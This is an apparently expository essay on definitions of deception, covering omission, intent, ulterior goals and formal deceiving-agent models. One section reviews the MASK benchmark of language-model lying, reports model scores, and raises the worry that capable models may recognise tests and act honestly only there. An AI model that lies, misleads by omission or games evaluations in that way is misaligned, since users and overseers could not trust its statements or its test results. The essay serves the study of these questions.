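Sakama adds deception by omission, which doesn't require the speaker to say anything. In this logic, the hearer's belief must be actually false and the speaker must have caused it. Michael therefore deceives Gertrude about the bridge, and Sartre's prisoner deceives nobody. The working definition gives the opposite answer in both cases. The logic also covers false information passed from person to person, as when Gertrude tells her brother that the bridge is safe. Intention is optional, so a speaker can deceive someone by accident.

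### Causing, allowing and keeping someone in the dark

The target's side has just as many variations. Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 definition covers eight forms of deception, which come from combining four changes in the target's beliefs with two ways of being responsible for them. They call causing the change deception "by commission" and allowing it deception "by omission". In these examples, a dealer knows that a car has been in a serious crash, and wants to sell it:

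| The buyer | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The dealer says that the car has never crashed. | A colleague mistakenly says so, and the dealer keeps quiet. |
| Keeps a false belief | The buyer assumes that there was no crash but notices a dent. The dealer blames a shopping trolley. | The buyer says how nice it is to find a car that has never crashed. The dealer doesn't correct him. |
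| Loses a true belief | The buyer has heard about the crash. The dealer talks about so many cars that the buyer forgets which one it was. | The buyer gets confused without any help, and the dealer doesn't put him right. |
| Fails to gain a true belief | The dealer hides the repair bill. | The buyer never asks, and the dealer never mentions it. |

The dealer who says that the car has never crashed clearly meets the working definition, and the dealer who blames a shopping trolley probably does too. Chisholm and Feehan say that sustaining a belief counts when the target would otherwise have given it up, and it seems natural to say that the dealer's story makes the buyer go on believing.

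Silence is harder to classify because the definition requires the deceiver to intend to "make" the target believe something. Silence can sometimes do this. If the buyer says "stop me if I've got anything wrong" and then remarks that the car has never crashed, a dealer who keeps quiet has in effect confirmed it. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that not speaking may even be lying when listeners can take the silence as communication.

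Someone can also leave a false belief uncorrected when nobody is waiting for an answer. Mahon's examples include letting someone believe a news story that a chief executive resigned for health reasons, when one knows the real reason was mismanagement, and not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus. In the first example, the newspaper made the reader believe the story. Sarkadi's 2020 wording, "make or cause", covers these cases only if an omission can be a cause, and people's judgements about this seem to depend on who had a duty to act. If a gardener stops watering the roses and they die, most people would say the gardener caused their death, but they wouldn't say this of the neighbours, who didn't water them either. Similarly, it seems fair to blame the buyer's false belief on the dealer's silence, but not on the silence of another customer who knew about the crash. The working definition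 doesn't mention duties, so it can't explain the difference.

In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) express Chisholm and Feehan's distinction between commission and omission in a logic of action and belief that Ingmar Pörn and others had developed. Pörn's operator E_a(p) means that a brings it about that p, so the first form of commission is roughly ¬p ∧ E_a(B_b(p)), meaning that p is false and a brings it about that b believes p. The 2019 model has no equivalent for omission because its only actions are asking and answering, so Donald can't choose to say nothing.

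The cases in the bottom half of the table involve no new false belief, and Mahon doubts that they are deception at all. Not knowing what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. According to Mahon, this makes the clients ignorant but doesn't deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth "deception". The working definition also excludes these cases, since the supposed deceiver doesn't intend the target to believe anything false.

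As in the Tweety example, however, withholding a fact can leave someone mistaken, not just ignorant. A trusting buyer may assume that a car has never crashed unless something suggests that it has. A dealer who hides the repair bill to preserve that assumption meets the working definition, but one who hides it so that a cautious buyer will suspend judgement does not.

Agents that use negation as failure are like the trusting buyer, because they treat missing information as evidence that something is false. The 2019 paper is inconsistent about this. In one derivation, Donald predicts that if he gives the unhelpful answer, Ivan will not believe the conclusion, but in another from the same starting point, he predicts that Ivan will believe the conclusion is false. The difference doesn't matter to Donald, who wants neither result, but a deceiver who wanted the target to believe the conclusion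 is false would need to know which prediction was right.

### Success and unplanned routes

Since the working definition covers failed attempts, Sarkadi and colleagues define success separately. Under their Definition 12, deception succeeds only if the target, Ivan, ends up with a belief that the deceiver, Donald, wants him to reach and thinks is false.

This doesn't require Ivan's belief to be false, so Sartre's prisoner counts as having successfully deceived the soldiers even though he sent them to the right place. It also doesn't require Donald to have intended anything, since he can desire a result without trying to bring it about. He may decide to tell the truth, and Ivan may still form the belief Donald wanted because he distrusts him, which is called unintended deception.

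Definition 12 also doesn't require Donald to have caused the belief. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who dresses to look like an expert. The customer comes to believe that the agent is an expert, but only because a friend said so. Heidenreich concludes that the agent has not deceived the customer, and this seems right. But if the agent knows that he is no expert and dressed up to win the sale, he attempted deception under the working definition, and the customer's belief counts as a success under Definition 12. Deception therefore also requires that the attempt cause the success.

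An attempt to deceive can fail even if it causes the intended belief. Suppose Donald tells Ivan that the BMW is safe, and Ivan doesn't believe him. The sales talk irritates Ivan so much that he walks out to the forecourt, where he sees an old poster from a motoring magazine that wrongly ranks the BMW as the safest car in its class. Ivan believes the poster and goes back in to buy the car. He would not have seen the poster if Donald had not lied, so the lie caused the belief that Donald intended. But the lie did not deceive Ivan, and Donald made the sale by luck.

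Philosophers of action call this a deviant causal chain. The requirement that a deceiver have a model of the target's mind doesn't rule this case out, since Donald had such a model and chose his words carefully. The check in Ivan's own procedure doesn't rule it out either, because it doesn't test where his belief about the BMW's safety came from.

A better remedy is the evidence condition. In the version Mahon defends, a deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the target's false belief rests. Donald didn't put up the poster, so he didn't deceive Ivan. A deceiver can meet this condition even if the deception doesn't go as planned. Suppose Donald forges a service record and leaves it on the seat for Ivan, who ignores it. Ivan's wife reads it and tells him that the car is safe. Donald didn't plan for her to read it, but Ivan's belief rests on the forgery, and it seems natural to say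 that Donald deceived them both.

The evidence condition also excludes ways of changing a mind that bypass reasoning. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England, Andrew has not deceived him. The equivalent is quite practical with software agents, since a saboteur could write "the BMW is safe" directly into Ivan's store of beliefs. If the saboteur thought this was false and wanted Ivan to buy the car, the act would count as deception under the working definition, though most people would call it tampering.

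One consequence of the condition is harder to accept. According to Mahon, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book purporting to prove that vampires exist, but not if he gets Ben to read such a book by someone else. Yet if Andrew recommends the book as reliable while thinking it nonsense, his recommendation is itself misleading evidence, and Ben may well believe the book because of it.

### Establishing what a language model believes

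Researchers can look up what Donald believes because a programmer wrote it down, but a language model has no such list of beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a model the same thing when it is under pressure and when it has no reason to lie. They count it as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts the other answer.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. Each example is about a proposition with a known answer, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent". The procedure for a yes-or-no proposition is as follows:

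1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which a person wrote to create a reason for saying something false. It may ask for a press statement, for instance, or for the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood.
2. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the proposition directly, three times, with no pressure.
3. They ask two related questions, to which a model that really held the belief should give matching answers.
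4. Another language model reads each reply and records which version of the proposition it supports, if any.
5. If the answers to the neutral questions agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B. They then compare B with the statement made under pressure, S.

If the model's statement (S) differs from its belief (B), it has lied. If its answers to the neutral questions are inconsistent, it has no belief on the matter and can't lie about it. One group of examples omits the neutral questions because the prompt contains the facts.

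Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires an intention to make the listener believe the statement, but they don't test for this intention. They try to build it into the prompts by choosing realistic situations in which the text could plausibly mislead someone and leaving out obvious fiction. They also avoid prompts that offer "new evidence", since these might change what the model believes.

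They tested about 30 models. The table gives the percentage of examples with each result for four of them, followed by the share in which the model lied at least once when the researchers ran the same prompt ten times:

| Model | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Lies at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 |
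| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 |

The benchmark's honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, therefore scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86.9 versus 73.4), although Llama stated its belief far less often. Llama rarely lied partly because it rarely had a stable belief to contradict. MASK thus applies the strict view of Michael and the bridge, under which a model that makes a confident claim without having a belief about it does not lie and loses no points.

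This complicates one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Some of the fall came from small models having no beliefs. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation for honesty was weaker but still negative.

Later models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 when it reasons before answering, and the top entry scores 96.3. Scores still vary widely between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3 per cent for the open model gpt-oss-120b and about 45 per cent for the model it assesses. Researchers can also raise the score by altering a model's internal activity as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation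 without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 per cent to as much as 81.2.

A forum post, *Smarter models lie less*, takes the newer scores as evidence that more capable models are more honest, but also lists reasons for doubt. Scores on the benchmark are already close to the maximum, developers may have trained their models to do well on it, and a capable model might recognise the scenarios as fictional and behave honestly only there. If so, the scores show how models behave when they think they are being tested, which may not be how they treat a real customer.

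### Objections to elicited beliefs

It is open to dispute whether an answer to a neutral question reveals a belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether language models have beliefs, and adopt a working definition in which a belief is an answer that the model gives without pressure and keeps to across related questions. To support this definition, they report that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases.

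This is reasonable evidence that the model can tell the two statements apart. But a model that told the same lie whenever anyone asked would pass every consistency check, and MASK would record the lie as its belief. Asking the model whether it lied doesn't solve this, since that answer could also be a lie. The neutral questions also come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the answers may show what the model says in that role more than what it believes in every role. Francis Ward and colleagues define belief by how an agent acts, which avoids relying on a model's answers.

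Weak beliefs can also pass the consistency check fairly easily. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question seven times in ten, with each answer independent of the others. It will answer "yes" three times in a row about 34 per cent of the time, and so pass the direct part of the test. The follow-up questions will screen out some of these cases, but MASK has no separate category for a belief that a claim is merely likely.

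Other objections concern the statement made under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks each reply against a single proposition, while models often lie about something else or mislead in some other way. In the paper's own test, a language model given the whole transcript often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. The researchers consider this less serious for comparing models, because a difference between two models is likely to show up anyway. It matters more for judging whether a particular reply was deceptive.

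It can be unclear whether a model has stated anything. In one example in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a user's draft claimed that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continued it in the same vein. MASK's judge recorded no commitment to the claim, whereas the automated detector under test counted continuing the draft as asserting the claim. Eleven of the detector's 13 false alarms on this kind of task were disagreements of this sort. Under the working definition, the test would be whether the model intended a reader to believe the claim while thinking it false, regardless of the wording.

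The benchmark does not penalize lies of omission. Its designers' forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, explains that they are scored as evasion, although they still manipulate what the user believes. A model could score 100 even if it answered every awkward question as Bob answered Alex, with a true remark that left out the important part.

MASK also measures nothing about the target. No one reads the press statements, so no one forms a false belief, and a clumsy lie counts the same as a convincing one. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. More honest models won slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.16) and could easily have been due to chance. With only 12 models, the comparison may have missed a real connection, but there is no strong reason to expect one. MASK measures whether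 a model will contradict its own beliefs, while an impostor wins by changing other players' beliefs, which it can often do without saying anything false.

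## What the ulterior goal adds

The working definition requires an ulterior goal, such as winning when an impostor in a social deduction game deceives the other players. Many definitions of deception, including the traditional one, have no such condition. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) describes human deception simply as intentionally causing false beliefs. The condition is useful to anyone building a deceiver, but whether it belongs in a definition is less clear.

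### How a goal selects what to say

A deceiver could tell a target many false things, nearly all of them pointless. Donald searches for an answer that would lead Ivan to conclude that he should buy the BMW. He does not consider the sale itself in this search, because the programmer has already worked out that a dealer who wants to sell a car should want the buyer to reach that conclusion.

*Strategic Deception in Agents*, Christian's 2004 master's thesis at North Carolina State University, describes an earlier program, a "deception planner", that also starts from what the deceiver wants the target to do. Its inputs include the deceiver's "ulterior goals" and the target's own goals, beliefs and possible actions. It outputs a list of statements, true or false, for the deceiver to make. The target doesn't know about the ulterior goals but makes a plan that brings them about.

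In Christian's example, Danielle's car has broken down, and she is walking to a petrol station to phone for help. A passer-by, who is a serial killer, wants her inside his house. The planner looks for a plan that would seem to get her car towed and would also take her into the house. It finds one, which is to go to the house and phone from there. It then works out what she must believe to choose this plan, and gives the killer three things to tell her:

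- There is a phone in his house, which is true.
- That phone works, which is false.
- The phone at the petrol station doesn't work, which is also false.

The last lie is necessary because phoning from the petrol station would take Danielle two steps, the same as phoning from the house. In the planner's model, targets choose the shortest plan they can find, so the planner searches for a lie to rule out every "competing plan" that is as short as the deceiver's. The ulterior goal also determines how long a lie has to last. Danielle will discover that the killer's phone is dead as soon as she tries it, but by then she will be in the house.

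The planner works backward from the target's goal and must keep choosing which unfinished plan to develop. An ordinary planner would favour the one that looked easiest to complete. Christian added an "ulterior goal heuristic", which estimates how many actions it would take to connect the ulterior goal to the plan. In one example, the target has three ways to get what they want:

| Plan | Actions in the whole plan | Actions from the one that achieves the ulterior goal to the end | Total |
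|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 1 | None achieves it | Infinite |

The planner discards C and develops A. But the target would prefer C, which takes only one action, so the deceiver would also have to lie about something that C depends on.

*Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) proposes a similar order of reasoning for simulated military agents. The agent first works out which opponent actions would let it succeed, then what the opponent would have to believe to act that way, and finally which uncertainties or biases it could exploit to create that belief. If the agent can reach its goal without the extra effort of deceiving, it will choose the honest plan. Benke and colleagues contrast this with recent programs for which deception is itself the goal. Those programs succeed by making an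 observer worse at guessing what they are trying to do, and they have no further goal that honesty might serve equally well.

Goals can also influence which kind of dishonesty an agent chooses. Caminada gives the example of a financial adviser. An adviser on commission has a reason to recommend whatever pays the most, so Caminada expects this adviser to lie or, more likely, to mislead clients with true information. An adviser who charges by the hour doesn't care which product the client buys. But clients usually can't judge the quality of advice, and real expertise takes time and money to acquire. This adviser therefore has a reason to seem knowledgeable without being so, and Caminada expects bullshit.

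Both advisers may have the same ulterior goal, to earn money. To get paid, the one on commission needs the client to believe that a particular fund is good, while the other needs the client to believe that the adviser is an expert.

Caminada suggests that clients test an adviser on a small part of the subject that they know well, as a reader might judge a magazine on world politics by its coverage of the reader's own country. This should work fairly well on the hourly adviser, whose ignorance is likely to show in many places, but less well on the one on commission, who may be accurate about everything except the fund he is selling.

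### Two readings of the condition

Christian's thesis defines only *strategic* deception as having an ulterior goal, and contrasts it with deceiving "for the sake of deceiving, or for an unstated purpose". The goal separates one kind of deception from others, much as an objective separates one kind of lie from others in the logic of Sakama and colleagues. Sarkadi and colleagues made the goal part of the definition of deception itself, so what they count as deception depends on what counts as a goal.

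In a chapter of the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi allows the false belief itself to be the goal, and treats it as a subgoal only if the deceiver wants something more. On this weak reading, the ulterior-goal condition adds nothing to the definition, because anyone who intends to make Ivan believe that the BMW is safe already wants him to believe it, either for its own sake or for some further end.

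A strict reading would add the requirement that the deceiver have a goal beyond the false belief, but this might exclude people who deceive for the sake of deceiving.

The strict test counts some practical jokes as deception but not others. If an office worker tells a colleague that a meeting is on the roof, in order to watch the colleague climb six flights of stairs, the joke passes because the false belief serves a further goal. If the worker convinces the colleague that the plastic fern by the lift is real, and never mentions it again, the joke fails because the worker wants nothing beyond the false belief. But it would be odd to say that the worker deceived the colleague about the meeting and not about the fern.

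In *On Lying*, Augustine distinguishes a person who tells a lie, perhaps unwillingly, from a liar, who loves lying and rejoices in "deceit for its own sake". He contrasts liars with people who lie to be good company, who would rather please others with the truth and lie only when they can't think of anything true that is pleasant enough. Either might claim to have served with the army in Persia without ever having left Rome. Someone who only wanted to be good company would tell an equally entertaining true story instead if they had one, but the liar would still tell the false one.

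This suggests that we can tell whether a deception is a means to something else by asking whether the deceiver would accept an honest way of getting the same result. On the strict reading, which requires an ulterior goal, only the person who lies to please others would count as a deceiver, even though Augustine thinks the person who lies for the pleasure of lying is the one properly called a liar.

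Compulsive deceivers raise a different problem, because their goal may be unknown. In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, Isaac and Bridewell (2014) discuss Munchausen by proxy, a disorder in which a carer tries to convince doctors that the person in their care has a chronic illness. They write that there appears to be an ulterior motive, but that there is no theory of what it is and the carers have no access to it. If a carer knows that a child is well and tries to make doctors think otherwise, then on the strict reading we couldn't be sure that this was deception until somebody had identified the motive. But the carer's belief and intention seem to be enough to make it deception.

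Kind deceptions usually pass the strict test because they serve a further goal. A friend who invents an errand to keep someone away from home before a surprise party does it for the sake of the party. A nurse who falsely tells a dying man that his estranged son has forgiven him may want to give him peace of mind, or may only want him to die believing it. The nurse deceives him in either case, so the definition should not depend on whether the nurse has a further goal.

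A defender of the strict reading could reply that people who act for reasons always have some further goal. The joker wants amusement, Augustine's liar wants pleasure, and the carer wants something they can't identify. The strict reading would then include all of them. But if everyone who deceives intentionally has a further goal, the condition excludes nobody and is redundant again.

The reply also seems slightly wrong about Augustine's liar. He enjoys deceiving people because he wants to deceive them, much as a chess player enjoys winning because they want to win. His pleasure comes from getting what he wanted, and doesn't have to be a separate purpose for lying.

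As part of a definition of deception, the ulterior-goal condition is either redundant or too narrow. It is still useful to a programmer, because an agent that wanted only to cause some false belief would have no reason to choose one falsehood over another.

### Whether the goal must be hidden or selfish

In ordinary speech, an "ulterior" motive is usually secret and often selfish, but the working definition requires neither. A car dealer's goal of making a sale can count as ulterior even though every customer knows about it. So can a friend's goal of throwing a surprise party, which is secret but not selfish.

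Isaac and Bridewell use "ulterior motive" to mean a goal that a speaker ranks above the goals that the conversation implies, especially the goal of saying only what one believes. It is usually secret but need not be, and a speaker may pursue it without saying anything false. In one of their examples, a patient asks for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, to treat a severe headache. The patient may want to take it for pleasure or sell it, even if the headache is real. An emergency doctor needs to know only whether the patient has an unstated purpose. A general practitioner may need to know what the purpose is, because the doctor should refuse someone who wants to sell the drug but treat an addict.

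Isaac and Bridewell count the intention to deceive as one kind of ulterior motive, though it usually follows from a more important goal. They rely on the ulterior motive instead of the intention to deceive, and use it to distinguish a bullshitter from a speaker who is merely ignorant. Peter Park and colleagues' definition doesn't require intention either, and has a similar clause about pursuing an outcome other than the truth. The working definition requires both an intention to deceive and an ulterior goal, and anyone with that intention automatically has an ulterior motive in Isaac and Bridewell's sense.

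Bridewell and Isaac's account in *Reasoning About Deceit* differs from the working definition on some deceptions meant kindly. In their example, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. Will then auditions for *American Idol*, where the judges laugh at him. If Alistair can otherwise tell good singing from bad, Bridewell and Isaac would explain his answer as a polite lie, in which one ordinary norm of conversation overrides another. They reserve "deception proper" for cases where some other goal outranks these norms, such as a salesman's desire to sell a car.

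Under the working definition, Alistair deceives Will if he thinks Will sings badly and intends Will to believe the compliment, because being supportive counts as an ulterior goal, just as making a sale does. This seems the better answer, since a polite motive doesn't stop the compliment from being deceptive.

The ulterior-goal condition has no moral weight by itself, since the serial killer and the friend planning a party both satisfy it. Augustine also uses purposes to classify lies rather than to define them. Later in his treatise (translated in *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Vol. III*), he lists eight kinds of lie. He rejects both those told only from a "lust of lying and deceiving" and those that help somebody and hurt nobody, such as a lie about where some money is, told to someone who would take it unjustly.

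### Whether people accept deception on a user's behalf

A deceiver's goal might still affect how people judge the deception. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, describe two views of what should matter. Isaac and Bridewell argue that to deceive ethically, a machine must be able to distinguish goals that help people from malicious ones. Sharkey and Sharkey, who write about social robots, focus on deception's harm to society rather than on who benefits. In the case of Will's audition, Alistair meant well but Will still made a fool of himself, which shows why good intentions may not be enough.

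Sarkadi and colleagues surveyed people about agents that deceive on someone else's behalf. They recruited 810 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from the 424 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. All 424 lived in the United States. Each participant read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a spokesperson for a drug company and a spokesperson for a government.

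The researchers assigned each participant to one of six groups. The deceiver was a human in three groups and an AI in the other three. In each set of three, the agent deceived somebody for the participant's benefit, deceived the participant for somebody else's benefit, or deceived one stranger for the benefit of another. The marketing agent never gave false information, but designed misleading offers to exploit many people's belief that a quarter is more than a third.

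Participants answered on scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated effect of each change in points, after adjusting for age, religiosity and other characteristics. The last two columns compare the participant's involvement with the stories about strangers:

| Rating | AI instead of human | Participant benefits | Participant is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral permissibility of the deceiver's behaviour | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
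| Moral permissibility of using the deceiver's services | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| Willingness to acquire the services | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Responsibility of the beneficiary | −0.53 | −0.16 | −0.42 |

Only the −0.53 was statistically significant. Participants held the beneficiary less responsible when an AI did the deceiving, perhaps because they could also blame its developers. Benefiting from the deception made almost no difference to how permissible people thought it was. Being the target lowered all five ratings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Sarkadi and colleagues argue that the study was large enough to detect small effects. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.27 is about −0.7 to 0.2, so people may well object somewhat more when they are the ones deceived.

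Participants' backgrounds mattered more. For each extra point of self-rated religiosity, participants rated the deceiver's behavior 0.21 points more permissible and trusted the deceiver 0.37 points more. The regression showed no effect of conservatism on trust, although the paper reports that conservatives trusted deceivers more.

The survey doesn't show whether a kind goal makes deception more acceptable. Its stories varied in who benefited, but the deceiver was always doing a job for someone else. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the agents by how well they fulfilled their duties. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (*Frontiers*, 2024) reports more direct evidence from a study in which people judged three kinds of robot deception. They accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lie about its own capabilities.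 These scenarios differed in what the lie was about as well as in its purpose, so kindness may not fully explain the difference in acceptance.

Even if people accept a kind lie, they may trust the liar less afterwards. Sarkadi and colleagues cite research that found that lies intended to help others can increase trust in the liar's benevolence but reduce trust in the liar's integrity.

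## Whether deception requires intent

The working definition makes deception an intention, but the 2019 model also produces a result that its authors call "unintended deception". It arises when a cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan who hardly trusts him. Ivan's trust (α) is 0.4, while Donald's skill (β) and his confidence in his model of Ivan (γ) are both 0.8. If the question is again whether the BMW is safe, the run goes as follows:

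1. Donald thinks the BMW is unsafe and a bad buy, but he wants Ivan to believe that he should buy it.
2. Donald simulates both possible answers. Only "it is safe" would lead Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants, so he plans to say that.
3. Donald estimates his chance of success as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. A cautious deceiver needs at least 0.75, so he changes his mind and says that the BMW is not safe.
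4. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75. He assumes that Donald is lying and believes that the BMW is safe.
5. Ivan concludes that he should buy the BMW.

Donald has told the truth and got the result he had hoped to get by lying.

Such results are common in the model. Because θ cannot exceed α, a cautious Donald always tells the truth to an Ivan whose trust is below 0.75, and a sceptical Ivan with that little trust always rejects it. A sceptical Ivan avoids the false conclusion only if he trusts Donald and Donald still thinks deception is too risky. A credulous Ivan whose trust was 0.4 would have believed the true answer and kept his money.

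Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. It can also help, because a reckless deceiver (Donald) sometimes lies to a target (Ivan) who doesn't trust him, and Ivan then rejects the lie. Both effects depend on the model's crude rule that a distrustful Ivan believes the opposite of what he hears.

### Desire without intention

Taken literally, the working definition rules out unintended deception, since it defines deception as an intention. The paper excludes false beliefs that Donald causes by acting at random because he didn't reason his way to them. The same reason applies here because, although Donald did reason about his answer, he predicted that Ivan would believe him and not want the car.

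The paper's tables of outcomes put "Yes" in the deception column for the run. Its diagram of the game seems to describe the same outcome better, labelling it "fail", meaning that Donald's attempt to be honest failed.

The paper's definition of success depends on what Donald desires, and he keeps his desire after he gives up his plan to lie, so the run still meets the definition. But people desire many things they aren't trying to bring about. A job applicant may hope that a rival misses the interview and still give the rival correct directions. If the rival suspects a trick and goes the other way, the applicant gets what they wanted without trying to.

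It also seems arbitrary for Donald's desire to determine whether he deceived Ivan. An honest dealer who doesn't care whether Ivan buys the BMW could give him the same true answer, and he could distrust her and draw the same false conclusion. Only Donald's case meets the paper's definition of success, although his desire affected neither his final answer nor Ivan's reaction. The desire shows that Donald is untrustworthy, since he would have lied if Ivan had trusted him enough, but not that he deceived Ivan on this occasion.

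The phrase "unintended deception" makes more sense if it works like "counterfeit money", which is not a kind of money. It then describes a case where someone has the kind of false belief that deception produces, but nobody has deceived them.

Donald would now meet the working definition if he told the truth because he expected Ivan to reject it, even if his words and their result were the same as in the original run. Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this kind of double bluff. Pavel is going to Pinsk and says so to the distrustful Trofim, intending him to conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk. Trofim draws that conclusion, so Pavel has deceived him.

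Donald can't plan a double bluff, but he nearly can. If he knew Ivan's threshold and had a rule for what Ivan will believe when Ivan distrusts an answer, he could lie whenever Ivan would believe him, tell the truth whenever Ivan wouldn't, and succeed every time. Sarkadi and colleagues say the sceptic's behaviour offers deceivers a "free-reward", because they get what they want without any costs of deception.

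### The case for requiring intent

Mahon gives two examples of deception without intent. In the first, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her.

On the dictionary definition, Steffi deceives Paul both times. Many philosophers, including Annette Barnes, Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, hold that nobody can deceive by accident or by mistake. They would say Steffi misled Paul. Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent, and "deceive" only for causing one intentionally.

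The working definition excludes Steffi's two remarks for different reasons. When she is wrong about the schedule, she believes what she tells Paul, whereas a deceiver must disbelieve what the target is meant to believe. That is enough to exclude the remark without considering her intention. The definition needs the condition about intention to exclude the ambiguous remark, because Steffi could well believe that nobody is giving a talk on C. S. Lewis. She would then disbelieve what Paul comes to believe, and only her lack of intention would keep her from being a deceiver.

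Another argument for requiring intent is that blame depends on it. "You deceived me" is usually an accusation, and "I honestly thought it was true" is usually a good answer to it. Intention does often make people more blameworthy, but not always, and carelessness can make them blameworthy too. A friend who lies to keep a surprise party secret intends to cause a false belief but deserves little blame. A dealer who sincerely tells customers that a car is fine may deserve a lot of blame if he couldn't be bothered to read the recall notice.

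A stronger argument is that knowing an agent's intention helps to predict what it will do next. Suppose a program that sells cars tells customers that a car is safe when the car has failed its inspection. If the cause is an out-of-date database, an engineer can fix the problem by updating it. If the program intends customers to believe that the car is safe, the update may only give it more information to hide. If the engineer stops it from saying "safe", it may instead mention that the car passed its inspection last year. The engineer needs to know which kind of program this is, and a definition of deception that covered both would not help.

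If deception didn't require intent, it would also be indistinguishable from misinforming. A stopped clock, an old bus timetable and a careful weather forecaster who turns out to be wrong all cause false beliefs. Someone investigating deception would then have to study every source of error.

### The case against requiring intent

Those who reject the requirement can appeal to ordinary speech, in which people say that appearances deceive and that they have deceived someone without meaning to. Mahon lists Raphael Demos, Jonathan Adler, Bernard Gert, and Chisholm and Feehan among the philosophers who allow deception to be inadvertent or mistaken.

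This view can keep the distinctions that its opponents care about. For example, a course handout from the University of Arkansas defines deception as causing someone to have a false belief, and separates intentional from inadvertent deception. Inadvertent deception includes the "mistaken deceiver", such as Steffi when she is wrong about the schedule, and "faulty inference", such as Paul's conclusion about C. S. Lewis. In these terms, the working definition covers intentional deception and attempts at it, but not inadvertent deception.

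The other main argument against requiring intent concerns the victims. If an honest dealer unknowingly sells Ivan a car with unsafe brakes, Ivan is in as much danger as if the dealer had lied, and he may need the same warning or refund. A regulator whose definition of deception requires intent might overlook him.

Two events can do the same harm and still deserve different names. A murder and a fatal accident both kill someone, but only the first is called "murder", because murder requires intent. Philosophers disagree about whether "deceive" is more like "murder" or more like "kill". Ordinary speech doesn't settle this, since someone who says "I didn't mean to deceive you" could be apologizing for having deceived or denying having done so.

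This disagreement matters less for the working definition than it might seem, because Sarkadi and colleagues chose a meaning for "deception" that suited the agents they wanted to build. Their choice of word is unusual but not an error. The argument about victims is more serious because it gives a reason to keep track of cases that the definition excludes, though this can be done under a name other than "deception".

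### False beliefs that a speaker foresees

Some speakers expect to cause a false belief but don't aim to, which places them between deliberate deceivers and honest speakers who don't foresee any misunderstanding. Suppose Donald, a car dealer, is legally required to report safety defects. He therefore tells Ivan that the BMW is unsafe, knowing that Ivan will believe the opposite. Donald may even be pleased about this.

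A useful test is whether Donald would have given the same answer if he had expected Ivan to believe it. If so, he was obeying the law, and Ivan's false belief was a side effect. If he would have lied instead, despite the law, he told the truth to mislead Ivan, as Pavel did. The working definition counts Donald as a deceiver only in the second case.

This seems right as far as his answer goes, but Donald may also be able to prevent the misunderstanding, perhaps with an inspection report in his desk that would convince even Ivan. If he forgets about the report, he is careless. If he keeps it in the desk so that Ivan will go on thinking the car is safe, he has begun to intend the false belief. But he is maintaining that belief by silence, and the definition is unclear about whether that counts.

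In advertising, the false belief is often a means to a sale. A company may print "no cholesterol" on a bottle of sunflower oil. The claim is true, but some shoppers will conclude that rival brands of sunflower oil contain cholesterol, which they don't. A company that prints the words only because a labelling rule requires them merely foresees this mistake. But if the company expects to sell more oil because of the mistake, its plan depends on it, and it is hard to believe that the company doesn't intend it. An executive might reply that the company only wanted to sell oil, but selling oil is the ulterior goal, and a company can have that goal and still intend to deceive.

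### Self-deception

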